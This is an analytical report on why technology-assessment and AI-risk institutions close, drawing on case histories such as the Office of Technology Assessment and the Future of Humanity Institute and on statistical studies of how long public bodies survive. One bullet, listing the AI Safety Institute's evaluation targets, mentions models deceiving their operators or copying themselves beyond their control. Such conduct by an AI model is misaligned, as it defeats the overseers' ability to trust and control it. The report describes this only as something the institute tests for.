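# Why technology risk research institutions close, and what makes AI safety centres last

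## What technology risk institutions are and what counts as closing

A technology risk institution is an organisation that studies what a technology may do to people and societies, and reports to those who can act on the findings. Canada founded its Science Council in 1966, the US Congress founded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and several European parliaments later set up their own offices. Universities, and later governments, set up bodies to study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these institutions have closed. Congress stopped funding its office in 1995, and the University of Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute, an early home of research on AI risk, in 2024. Proposed explanations for the closures include a hostile new government, too few defenders, a university's loss of interest, reliance on a single donor and dependence on the founder. Anyone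 setting up an AI safety centre to last at least ten years needs to know which of these explanations are right.

Much of the older work is called technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions. There is no single authoritative definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). In the 1972 Act that created the office, Congress asked for "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who had introduced a first bill in 1967, wanted assessors to look for good, bad and uncertain consequences, and to set out the benefits and risks of each course of action while leaving the choice to the legislator. He also wanted them to concentrate on short-term effects that they could predict with some confidence, which would have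 ruled out most of what the Future of Humanity Institute later worked on.

European practice grew wider. *Embracing Variety* (Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich, 2014), a comparison of assessment bodies across Europe, describes expert analysis as the base of every body's work. Some bodies add meetings with industry, campaigners or ordinary citizens, and some also try to start a public debate. The OECD's *Technology assessment for emerging technology* (2023) reports that governments now also want assessment to guide research and development.

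### Four kinds of institution

Offices that serve a legislature work mainly for its members. The American office had 190 staff and a budget ten to fifteen times what a European counterpart could expect. The Flemish parliament in Belgium had a small office, the Institute Society and Technology, whose board had sixteen seats, half of them filled by members of the parliament, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the European network of such offices.

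Other bodies, including AI safety institutes, sit under a minister or a president. The Science Council of Canada advised the federal government, but in practice it chose its own subjects and worked with "virtual autonomy from ministerial direction" (The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Science Council of Canada*).

University centres have a host, a larger organisation that legally employs the staff and handles the money. Parliaments and ministries can be hosts too. A university centre's money often comes from outside the university. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good and published on AI risk, drew on philanthropic grants. These included two awards totalling £2.4 million that were recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large American funder.

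Independent nonprofits employ their own staff and keep their own accounts. The Centre for the Governance of AI became one when it left the Future of Humanity Institute. A faculty or minister cannot shut these nonprofits down, but they have no host to cover salaries when funding falls short.

Some institutions fit more than one of these categories or move between them. The Danish Board of Technology began as a public body serving parliament, but since 2012 it has been a foundation that earns its income from commissioned work.

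An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain founded the first, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives it three jobs. It evaluates models, it does basic safety research, and it passes information between companies, governments and researchers. The evaluations cover four things:

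- whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon
- what harm it might do to society in ordinary use
- how well its safeguards hold
- whether it could deceive its operators or copy itself beyond their control

The institute does not declare any system safe and is not responsible for decisions to release one. AI safety institutes differ from the older offices in that their main purpose is testing. The 1972 Act forbade Congress's office to run laboratories or test facilities.

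The lack of regulatory power may affect how long an institution survives. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed twelve studies of how long central-government bodies last. Where those studies found that a body's function affected its survival, regulators lasted longer than other bodies and advisory bodies closed sooner. An AI safety institute seems more like an advisory body with a laboratory than a regulator.

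### How an institution ends

Scholars of public administration disagree about when a public body has ended. Some count almost any reorganisation, even a new name, because each is a political act that may hide a real break. Others count only disbandment. Partly for this reason, the share of bodies that "ended" in the twelve studies ranges from 37 to 75 per cent. The share also depends on how many years a study covers. Two of the studies report nearly the same total, 75 and 72 per cent, but the annual rate is 1.0 per cent in one and 3.1 per cent in the other.

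Those yearly figures understate the hazard rate, which is the chance that an institution still open at the start of a year closes during that year. Dividing the share of institutions that closed by the number of years does not account for the shrinking pool of survivors. In the study with the 3.1 per cent figure, 109 of 153 bodies ended within 23 years, leaving 44. A constant hazard rate *h* would satisfy (1 − *h*)^23 = 44/153, so *h* would be about 5.3 per cent.

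Closure here means the end of an institution as a working organisation, and it can come about in four ways.

**Repeal** means that the legislature abolishes the body or the law it operates under. Denmark's public board operated under a 1995 Act until it was abolished in June 2012, according to EPTA.

**Loss of money.** An institution can lose its budget while the law that created it stays in force. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office still exists in law, but it has no director, staff or funds. The German state of Baden-Württemberg closed its Academy for Technology Assessment (Akademie für Technikfolgenabschätzung in Baden-Württemberg) at the end of 2003 while cutting its budget. The academy said farewell in its *Jahrbuch 2002* (2003), eleven years after its founding.

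**Non-renewed contracts.** A host lets the staff's contracts run out. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty that hosted it decided in late 2023 not to renew contracts, some months before the institute closed.

In a **merger**, another organisation absorbs the institution's work. When the Flemish parliament gave up its institute, the Flemish government moved the research and much of the budget to VITO, a technological research organisation, where the staff were offered jobs. According to EPTA, the parliament first considered keeping the advisory half for itself, under a committee of legislators and scientists, but soon dropped the idea, and that work ended.

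An institution can lose its function without closing, if it no longer has the staff, independence or freedom to publish that its task needs. Loss of function is harder to date than closure, and the date chosen affects which events can count as causes. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024 but had been under a freeze on hiring and fundraising since 2020. Dating its effective end to 2020 rather than 2024 rules out anything that went wrong in between as a cause.

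An institution can change its name without closing or losing its function, though a new name can accompany either. The Flemish institute took a new name after an evaluation in 2008 and continued for four more years. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025, with a broader remit, and the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists it as active. The US centre, part of the Commerce Department, also started as the AI Safety Institute, then became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026. A study that counted new names as closures would have recorded the US centre as closing twice. After a renaming, researchers need to check whether the staff, tests and publications are still there.

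### The main cases

| Institution | Years | Host | Source of money | Official reason for closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science Council of Canada | 1966–1992 | Federal government | Federal budget | Streamlining government |
| Office of Technology Assessment | 1972–1995 | US Congress | Yearly appropriations | Smaller government; duplication of other bodies' work |
| Danish Board of Technology | 1986–2012 | Public body serving parliament | State funds and commissions | None in EPTA's record |
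| Academy for Technology Assessment, Baden-Württemberg | 1992–2003 | State foundation | State budget | Budget savings |
| Institute Society and Technology, Flanders | 2000–2012 | Flemish parliament | Parliament's budget | A parliament should not finance research |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005–2024 | University of Oxford | Private donors and research grants | Review of research structures |
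| Global Priorities Institute | 2018–2025 | University of Oxford | Philanthropic grants | None given |
| AI Security Institute, Britain | 2023– | UK government | Public funds | Still open |
| The US centre | 2023– | US Commerce Department | Public funds | Still open |

### How to test an explanation

A weakness helps explain closures only if institutions with it closed more often than institutions without it. Checking this requires comparing the closed institutions in such a table with survivors, not just looking for what the closed ones had in common. Suppose that ten institutions closed and all ten depended on a single funder. If forty survivors also depended on a single funder, that dependence alone would not explain which institutions closed.

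Flanders and Denmark both lost their public technology assessment offices in 2012. *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*, a study of the Belgian case, describes the Flemish decision as largely out of step with the growth of technology assessment across Europe. The Flemish institute therefore probably closed for local reasons, and the two closures alone don't show that European parliaments had turned against technology assessment.

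The large statistical studies avoid this problem by tracking both the organisations that survived and those that closed, but they help with only some of the cases. The review by Kuipers and colleagues covered only central government, leaving out nonprofits and other non-state bodies. For Oxford's institutes and independent AI safety groups, there is little choice but to compare a handful of cases by hand, and so few cases can support only modest conclusions.

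Closures also tend to have several causes. *How Nonprofits Close* (Duckles, Hager and Galaskiewicz, 2008) lists factors that organisational theorists have blamed for closures, including youth, small size, internal conflict, weak management, a poor niche and a lack of political legitimacy. One struggling organisation can easily have all of these. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (Ough, 2024) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, at the institute's wake, called its death "overdetermined".

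The official reason for a closure may be true, partly true or merely polite. Canada's 1992 budget, for example, presented the end of the Science Council as streamlining. Dufour and Kinder point out in *Canada requires a new, effective and inclusive science advisory architecture* that the cuts saved $22 million in total, a sum they consider trivial, and argue that the council's independent advice had become unwelcome. But their evidence that it was unwelcome is the budget itself, so the argument is circular. The four bodies that the budget speech named for elimination all studied public questions and gave advice, which fits the suspicion that the government no longer wanted such advice. However, under the heading of streamlining, the Government of Canada's *The Budget Papers* (1992) also cover a steamship company and the Veterans Land Administration, and unwelcome advice would not explain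 the inclusion of a steamship company. The most likely reading seems to be that a general streamlining happened to suit ministers in the council's case, but the budget documents do not prove it.

Two questions help to sort such claims, and each case here has to face both.

*Would the institution have closed without this cause?* The evidence is mostly whether the supposed cause came before the decision, and whether the people who decided had another motive that would have been enough. This question is known to mislead when two causes were each sufficient. The institution would have closed even if one of them had been absent, so a careless reader could conclude that neither was a cause. The answer shows only that removing one weakness would not have saved the institution, which is still useful to know.

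If a similar body with the same weakness survived, the weakness alone was not enough to cause the closure, and the next step is to find what the survivor had that the closed body lacked. Both similarity and survival can be hard to judge. In November 2024, Ough noted that the Global Priorities Institute, a comparable organisation, had survived the same Oxford faculty's bureaucracy. This was a fair point against blaming the faculty alone, but the institute closed eight months later. Its closing notice gives no reason, so the second closure does not show that the faculty was at fault, though it weakens the comparison.

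The AI safety institutes are especially exposed to this problem because the oldest is only three years old. Two of the studies that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed found that organisations face extra danger in adolescence, roughly their sixth to tenth year, which no AI safety institute has reached. By then, an organisation's founders may have left office and its opponents have had time to study its record.

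## Political turnover as the cause

Political turnover is the most studied explanation for the closure of public bodies. On this account, a body closes because its founders lose power to opponents who never wanted it. For decades most scholars gave this explanation little weight because they believed that government bodies hardly ever closed. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the best-known early count of closures in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of 175 bodies that existed in the US executive departments in 1923, he found that only 27, about 15 per cent, had gone by 1973.

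If a constant share *h* of the surviving bodies closed each year, then (1 − *h*)^50 = 148/175, so *h* is about 0.33 per cent. At that rate, 97 in every 100 bodies would last ten years, and the founders of an AI safety centre would have little reason to worry that an election would close it.

But Kaufman compared a list of bodies from 1923 with one from 1973, so a body that opened in 1930 and closed in 1945 appears in neither. The bodies on the 1923 list had also already survived their early years. His closure rate could therefore be much too low. If 5 per cent of bodies closed each year, only about 13 per cent of those founded in 1933 would have lasted until 1973, and the rest would never have entered his count. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, makes this criticism and adds that bodies outside the executive departments may be less durable than those inside. He gives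 Kaufman's result as 27 closures among 421 bodies, but 246 of the 421 were founded after 1923 and were counted only because they still existed in 1973.

Lewis used the US government's official manual to identify 426 bodies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997, and followed them year by year. He counted a body as ended if it disappeared along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed.

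By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 bodies had ended, or 59 per cent. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a summary of Lewis's article, gives this figure, but the article itself prints 62 per cent. That looks like a slip, and may come from dividing by 403, the number of bodies left in one of Lewis's checks after he dropped the temporary ones.

Of the 426 bodies, 251 closed over a combined 6,550 years of existence, a rate of about 3.8 per cent a year. This is more than eleven times the rate from Kaufman's figures. At 3.8 per cent a year, about 68 in every 100 bodies would last ten years. Some of the 251 partly survived, because Congress or the president often moved their staff and some of their work elsewhere.

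### What a hostile government adds

Lewis argues that politicians who fail to stop the creation of a new body try to close it when they have the votes. One of his examples is a research organisation, the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which had annoyed members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices. The conservative Farm Bureau Federation had long opposed it, and Southern conservatives objected to the racial content of a community survey it had run in Mississippi. After the Eisenhower administration took office, its agriculture secretary closed the bureau and split the work between two other services.

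An institution's failures can also give politicians an opportunity to change or close it, though the outcome depends on who is judging. In 1950 and 1951, congressional investigators examined the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Both parties agreed that outsiders had too much influence over its loans, but Democrats wanted to reorganise it and Republicans wanted to abolish it.

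To test the argument, Lewis compared each body's political surroundings in every year with those at its founding. He recorded whether a different party now held the House of Representatives (23 per cent of the yearly observations), whether a different party held the presidency (46 per cent), and whether one party held both Congress and the presidency. He then fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, in which all bodies of the same age share a baseline risk and each circumstance multiplies it:

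hazard at age *t* = baseline at age *t* × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

For a yes-or-no circumstance, *x* is 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not, and the circumstance multiplies the risk by exp(*b*). The model also controlled for war, unemployment, the party in power and whether a statute had created the body.

The hazard of closure rose by about 67 per cent when the president came from the party opposed to the founding president's. A new majority in the House made no clear difference by itself. The hazard was greatest when a body founded under one party's full control passed into the full control of the other, for which Lewis reports an increase of 236 per cent. He seems to have added the separate percentages together, but effects in a Cox model multiply. His printed coefficients for the full switch (−0.14, 0.41, 0.56 and 0.75) sum to 1.58, and exp(1.58) is about 4.9, so the hazard is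 nearly five times the baseline. The 0.56 is the effect of unified government itself, which raises the risk whoever the founders were. A body that goes from its founders' unified government to their opponents' is exposed to that effect both before and after the switch, so the switch itself multiplies its risk by about 2.8. This is probably the best single number for the effect of turnover in the United States.

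Lewis's model also separates the effect of hostility to the founders from that of a general preference for smaller government. Republican presidents closed more government bodies than Democratic presidents did, even after Lewis controlled for who founded them.

In 1995, the new Republican majority in Congress had promised to eliminate three science agencies in the Interior Department: the Bureau of Mines, the National Biological Service and the Geological Survey. It eliminated the first and moved most of the second into the third. The Geological Survey, founded in 1879, continued as before. The same election threatened all three agencies, so something besides the election must explain the different outcomes. The same Congress also stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. On the averages in Lewis's model, the election should not have increased the office's risk, because a new House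 majority alone had shown no clear effect and the return of divided government lowers the risk.

### Why a young body is not yet safe

The economist Anthony Downs thought that an agency is most vulnerable when it is new and gains protectors as it grows. Theories of how politicians design agencies imply that the risk of closure instead rises with age, because founders protect the agency at first but gradually leave office. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, later proposed that the risk first rises and then falls, because politicians need time to learn what they have created.

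In their model a politician cannot know in advance whether a new body will bungle its work or defy its masters. News of either is rare. Closing the body is expensive and practically impossible to undo, so it pays to wait for more evidence. Let *Z*(*t*) be the losses that the body has caused the politician by age *t*, and λ the rate at which an average body causes them. In simplified form, the politician keeps an eye on the excess:

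*S*(*t*) = *Z*(*t*) − λ*t*

and closes the body the first time *S*(*t*) rises above *C* + *W*, where *C* is the cost of closing it and *W* the value of waiting to learn more. A new body has no record, so its hazard starts at zero. Over the next few years the worst bodies cross the line and the hazard climbs. After that the bodies that remain are mostly ones with few failures, and the hazard falls again.

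A higher *C* means fewer closures among bodies of every age. Carpenter and Lewis therefore predicted, counterintuitively, that governments short of money would close fewer bodies. Severance pay, transferring programmes and winning over a body's defenders with favours all cost money now, while the savings may never come.

They tested both predictions on a cleaned version of the earlier data, which covered 398 bodies, of which 227 (57 per cent) had ended. Closures were rarer when deficits were large, as predicted. This result is somewhat fragile: it shrank when they controlled for the number of new bodies created each year, and in one of three models it was no longer statistically significant. The effect of turnover was more robust. Using Cox models, they estimated that a change from unified government under a body's founders to unified government under the founders' opponents multiplied the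 hazard of closure by about 3.5.

The age at which the risk of closing peaks is less clear. The raw curve peaks at about five years. Carpenter and Lewis's smooth curves peak between five and twelve years, and they conclude that the risk peaks at twelve. When they estimated the risk separately for each year of age, the approach that assumes least, it was highest in years two and five, which were too close to tell apart. The odds of closing in year two were about double those in year one. Even the low risk in the first year is uncertain, because its difference from year five is only just significant at the 10 per cent level.

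So survival so far is weak evidence that a body two or three years old will last. It has come through the one year in which the model predicts almost no closures, and its risk of closure may be at its peak or still rising. Carpenter and Lewis expect the peak to come later where a body's output is hard to observe. That probably applies to an AI safety institute, because a danger its testers miss may take years to appear. A late peak would also fit the finding that organisations are at extra risk in their sixth to tenth years.

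### Britain

A British government normally controls the House of Commons, and no separately elected president can protect a public body from it. If American patterns held, a change of government should be more likely to end public bodies in Britain than in the United States. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, expected to find this. They followed 723 bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, of which 420 ended. They placed each government on a left–right scale by analysing the text of its budget speeches, and measured how far the government of the day was from the one that had founded each body.

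The distance made no detectable difference. The hazard ratio was 1.001, and the margin of error ruled out an effect of more than about 12 per cent in either direction for a typical change in distance. Governments further to the right closed more bodies, whoever had founded them, as Republicans did in the American data. Heavier public debt raised the risk of closure for bodies in their third to seventh years and lowered it for younger and older ones, which only partly agrees with the American finding on deficits.

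Greasley and Hanretty suggest several reasons why political turnover had no effect. British governments may not build their own preferences into new bodies as American ones do. They may avoid closing bodies the other party created for fear that it will retaliate later. Or the bodies' leaders may adjust to new ministers just enough to make closure pointless, which would save the bodies but leave them somewhat less independent.

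The party in power changed only once in those years, when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 1997, so the result depends heavily on how one incoming government behaved. Norway had more changes of government, and *The Politics of Structural Reform*, a thesis on 142 Norwegian agencies between 1980 and 2014, found a much higher risk of closure after such changes. A parliamentary system alone does not seem to remove the danger.

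Turnover within a party may also matter. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) covers Britain's executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. These agencies, which Greasley and Hanretty left out, deliver services for ministers. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the press was paying close attention. A minister who takes over from someone in the same party has the same reason to want achievements of their own.

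A strong record apparently gave agencies little protection from closure. James and colleagues found no link between missed targets and closure, and the replacement agencies performed no better than the ones ministers had closed. The study does not prove that quality never counts, because official targets are a crude measure and an agency can meet all of them while exasperating its minister. Agencies that relied less on money voted by Parliament were somewhat safer.

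A body's purpose seems to offer more protection from closure. Greasley and Hanretty found that regulators ran about half the risk of bodies set up to represent citizens or user groups. Bodies set up to supply technical expertise, the category closest to an AI safety institute, ran about a quarter less risk, though that estimate fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They attribute the lower risk to the credibility a government loses when it closes a body whose independence the public relies on. The Food Standards Agency, which Labour set up in 2000 after a decade of food scares, is an example. Press reports after the 2010 election suggested that the new government was considering abolishing it. Ministers kept the agency and its food safety work but took away its responsibility for food labelling, where it had argued against retailers' interests.

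Counting only closures would miss what happened to that agency. Bertelli and Sinclair (2016) make this point in a study of a British mass reorganisation, in which ministers decided the fate of many bodies together. They treat each decision as a series of choices about how independent a body should be, what form it should take and where its functions should go. They argue that an analysis of survival alone would have hidden every effect of party conflict in their data. The finding that distance from the founders made no difference may therefore hold for closure but not for loss of function.

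In the coalition government's reorganisation, ministers were less likely to close bodies that featured often in newspapers popular with the government's core supporters, according to *Mass administrative reorganization, media attention, and the paradox of information* (Bertelli, 2015). Coverage in papers read by the junior partner's supporters gave no such protection.

### The US science committees in 2025 and 2026

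When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress. In the American data, bodies founded by Democrats faced the highest risk of closure under that combination. The federal government then had about 1,000 advisory committees, in which mostly unpaid outside experts advised agencies on subjects such as vaccines and asteroids. In February, Trump ordered agencies to disband unnecessary ones.

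About 160 committees, or 15 per cent, closed in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. The yearly average since 1997 had been 39, or about 4 per cent. Six of the 2025 closures came before the change of president. Agencies had advised against almost a third of the closures. Only six new committees were formed in 2025, compared with an average of 47.

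Science and health were hit hard. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, which reprints an analysis by the journal *Nature*, gives these figures:

| Agency | Advisory committees closed |
|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 77, more than a quarter of the total (two in fiscal 2024) |
| National Science Foundation | 14 of 52 |
| NASA | 6 of 11 |
| Department of Energy | 6, with one new committee in their place |

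The health department's committee on long COVID lost its charter before it had held a meeting, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). The White House told reporters that the closed committees were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective".

Some of these closures plainly reflect political turnover. *Project 2025*, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, had attacked the Treasury's committee on racial equity and a Census Bureau committee on racial and ethnic populations, and the administration closed both. But Bloomberg Law also lists closed committees on fruit and vegetables and on the danger of lithium batteries in aircraft, which had no obvious partisan enemies. The administration also closed a 58-year-old State Department council on American schools overseas, which had survived every Republican president since Richard Nixon, including Trump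 in his first term. In that term, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Trump had called for ending a third of the committees that no law required and tried to cap the total at 350. The total was still far above that when he returned to office. A change of party cannot explain why these committees closed in 2025 and not in 2017, so this administration's determination must be part of the explanation.

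The committees also cost very little to close. The fruit and vegetable committee spent $81,000 in its last full year, mostly on flights to Washington. The committees had no large staff to pay off and no programme to move, so the closing cost *C* in the learning model is close to zero, and a large federal deficit does not protect them.

The number of closures can overstate or understate the damage. The National Institutes of Health passed much of the work of its closed grant-review boards to temporary panels, which lack the legal guarantees of openness and balance. Other committees stayed open, but several lost their function. The health secretary replaced all 17 members of the government's main vaccine panel with his own appointees, though a federal judge later temporarily blocked the appointments. In April 2026 the president dismissed the whole National Science Board, which has 22 members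 according to Scientific American and 25 according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration met on 15 days in 2025, down from 41 the year before, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group.

### How much turnover explains

The numbers come mostly from bodies unlike the ones in this report. Lewis left out advisory commissions and research institutions, though he kept the Office of Technology Assessment, so his estimates describe agencies that run programmes or enforce rules. Advisory bodies make up nearly half of the observations in Greasley and Hanretty's data, and distance from the founders had no effect on them. The evidence that turnover causes closures is therefore weakest for the bodies most like technology risk institutions. The mass closure of science committees suggests that turnover does affect such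 bodies, but it is one episode under one president.

The AI safety institutes also do not fit the simple explanation that institutions close when a different party takes power. A Conservative government founded the British institute, and a Democratic president founded the US centre. Control of both passed to the opposing party within about fourteen months, and both are still open. Oxford's two institutes were not under a government, so the explanation does not apply to them.

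Friendly governments close bodies too. The Institute for Government's *All change* blames constant reorganisation in Britain partly on a habit of abolishing and recreating organisations as a substitute for showing progress, which can happen without a hostile party in power. The American figures allow a rough calculation. If 46 per cent of a body's years fall under a president from the other party, and the hazard of closure is 1.67 times as high in those years, about four closures in ten still happen under a president from the founders' own party. Without the extra hazard under unfriendly presidents, the average would fall from 3.8 to about 2.9 per cent a year.

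## Too few defenders as the cause: the Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment was one of the first federal bodies that the new Republican majority in Congress managed to close in 1995, although several members who argued for closing it praised its work. A common explanation is that few of its many admirers were willing to fight for it.

### What Congress built in 1972

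Congress wanted the office mainly so that it would have expertise to match the president's. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, traces the idea to the early 1960s, when members were voting on space and weapons programmes they could not evaluate. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took advice from the same scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend its money. Daddario, whose subcommittee took up the problem, also wanted early warning of the harm technology might do, especially to the environment. This early-warning role drew opposition from critics who called it "technology harassment" and from some members who feared the new body would start making policy for them.

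The bill's sponsors promised that the office would only supply information. Their draft let the president appoint four members of the governing board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, warned that the president would end up choosing the director, so the House gave all the seats to members of Congress. It then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118. Democrats voted heavily in favour and Republicans split almost evenly, 76 to 79.

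Under the final law the board had twelve voting members, six from each chamber and six from each party, and its chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years. A study could begin only if a committee chair or the board asked for it, or if the director proposed it after consulting the board, so an ordinary member of Congress could not order one. A committee chair could pass on a request from the committee's senior minority member or from a majority of the committee.

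A full study usually took 18 months to two years. Staff brought in contractors early to help define the questions, and took advice from panels of unpaid outside experts. Other specialists reviewed the work before publication. The finished report set out several possible policies and the likely results of each, but the office was not allowed to recommend one. The office's supporters said that both sides in a debate often quoted the same report (Leary, 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*).

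The office produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995, but in inflation-adjusted terms it peaked in 1992.

Sources give different staff numbers for the office because they count different people. The lower figure, 143, is the legal limit on the office's own employees from 1985 onwards. The higher figure, about 190, comes from later budget documents, in which the total rose from 143 to 193 in 1992 although the limit had not changed. The Congressional Research Service suspects that the office had begun to include contractors in the total.

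The 1972 Act also created an advisory council, made up mostly of people from outside government. Early supporters of the office had hoped that these outsiders would help choose its subjects, but the board soon pushed them aside. The office's first study, on generic drugs, was for a subcommittee run by Senator Edward Kennedy, who also chaired the board. The board went ahead without the council because the council was not due to meet for another month. Harold Brown, the council's chairman, resigned in 1975, and Kunkle attributes his resignation to the council's marginal role. A stronger council might have given the office allies outside Congress with a stake in its survival.

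### An earlier escape

The office nearly closed in the late 1970s, when Democrats controlled Congress. Daddario, its first director, left in 1977. His successor, the environmentalist Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of subjects, sought more independence from the board and left after about a year. In 1979 Jim Sasser, the Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded the office, passed on colleagues' complaints that its studies were mediocre, often duplicated other agencies' work and mostly ended up "gathering dust" in a warehouse.

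According to Kunkle, many insiders saw the next director, the physicist John Gibbons, as the office's last chance. Gibbons ended the cost overruns, surveyed committees every year about their needs and kept the office out of advocacy. These changes seem to have worked. In 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, found that members of both parties considered the office "highly credible". Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes this finding and adds that the project largely attributed this reputation to the office's efforts to avoid firm policy positions.

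### How Congress removed the money

In December 1994, Senate Republicans agreed on a package of changes to Congress's operations. They wanted to cut $200 million from its $2.4 billion budget, and they publicly supported abolishing the office. Early in 1995, Connie Mack, the Florida Republican who now chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for the office's funding, said he would end that funding. His House counterpart, Ron Packard, introduced a bill with no money for the office.

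| Date in 1995 | What happened | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | The House changes an amendment to save the office, so that it would provide $15 million and move the office into the Congressional Research Service | 228–201 |
| 21 June | The House rejects the changed amendment | 213–214 |
| 22 June | The House votes again and accepts it | 220–204 |
| 20 July | The Senate rejects a different plan to keep the office at $15 million | 54–45 |
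| 27 July | Negotiators from the two chambers agree to close the office | |
| 29 September | The office closes | |

Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who had long served on the office's board, proposed the House compromise, an amendment that would have cut the office's budget by about a third. Its one-vote defeat caused an uproar, because Democrats accused the Republican leaders of ignoring two members who were still trying to vote. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that the leaders agreed to set the result aside. Before the new vote, Packard told members that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed the amendment. About thirty Republicans supported it anyway, as did nearly all the Democrats.

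Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed the rescue plan in the Senate. Republicans held 54 seats and at least four of them backed Hollings, so at least four Democrats must have voted to close the office. One was Harry Reid of Nevada, who called the office "a luxury".

When the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, a small committee from both negotiates the final text. Such committees usually compromise, which might have saved part of the office. But AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995) reported that all but one of the Republicans likely to serve on the committee seemed to oppose the office. The committee adopted Reid's view, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), and Congress provided $3.6 million for an orderly closure. The day before the office shut, Houghton thanked its staff in the House (*In Memoriam*, 1995).

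### The charge of bias

Some critics thought the office served Democrats. The journalist Donald Lambro wrote in his 1980 book *Fat City* that its studies concentrated on Kennedy's interests and were always "right in line with Kennedy's views". The generic drugs study lends some support to the claim about Kennedy's interests, but studying a subject the chairman cared about doesn't show that the office adopted his views.

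The bigger dispute was over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the office published a sceptical study by the physicist Ashton Carter. The administration accused the office of exposing defence secrets, a charge that Kunkle says did not hold up. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in a paper that year that part of the office had put "the political goal of discrediting SDI" ahead of balanced analysis. It cited experts from the missile programme and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, who questioned the study's accuracy. Gibbons had three other analysts review the study, and they told him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that all three had been unsympathetic to missile defence. But its paper also praised the office's quality controls as comparable to those of its sister agencies. In 1988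 Senator Jesse Helms called the missile defence work "pernicious and distorted".

If this quarrel had caused the closure, the obvious time to act would have been soon after 1984, when Republicans held both the presidency and the Senate. They could not have closed the office without the Democratic House, but the office's budget kept growing. By 1995 the charge of bias had almost disappeared from the public case for closure. Packard spoke of the office's "invaluable service". Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican who wanted it closed, told the Senate that it had done good work (Congressional Record, 1995). *Pay Freeze and Staff Cuts Needed to Perfect Reformist Legislative Appropriation Bill*, by Heritage's own analyst Greenberg (1995), called it an agency that "many criticize as redundant" and did not mention bias. One of its Republican defenders, Curt Weldon, chaired the House subcommittee on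 military research.

A member who still resented the missile study could have cited duplication because it was a more respectable reason. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* reports that many Republicans saw a Democratic bias in the office, especially in its work on missile defence, and Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) blames the closure on "a political grudge". Granger Morgan, an engineer who studies science policy, once said that the office "was small, and it got lost in the dust" of a stampede to downsize. More recently, in CSRL's *Technology booms as congressional scrutiny withers* (2026), Morgan put part of the blame on the office's highly visible missile defence work.

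Resentment may well have lost the office some Republican votes, but it probably mattered more later, when Republicans opposed bringing the office back. According to a 2004 article in the journal *The New Atlantis*, their most important reason was the belief that the office was biased.

### Slowness and duplication

The complaint that the office was slow was fair. Robert Walker, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, objected that reports had come out after Congress had written the relevant legislation. The office's last director, Roger Herdman, admitted this sometimes happened, but said staff gave interim reports or testimony when committees asked. Part of the delay came from the outside review that made people trust the reports.

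But slowness is a reason to reform an office rather than close it, and AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) reported that reform was already under way. Walker also thought the office had done "a pretty decent job" on some long-term studies. In its early years, critics had complained that it produced too many short analyses. Late reports may have hurt the office mainly by giving committee chairs little reason to defend it.

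The main public argument for closing the office in 1995 was that it duplicated other agencies' work, an objection that predated the office. In 1972 H. R. Gross, an Iowa Republican, asked why Congress could not give the work to the General Accounting Office, its auditor. In 1970 the head of the Legislative Reference Service, later renamed the Congressional Research Service, had told Congress that either agency could do the job and that sharing overheads would save money. The official also warned that serious assessments would be controversial and that the service had no experience of defending its work in public.

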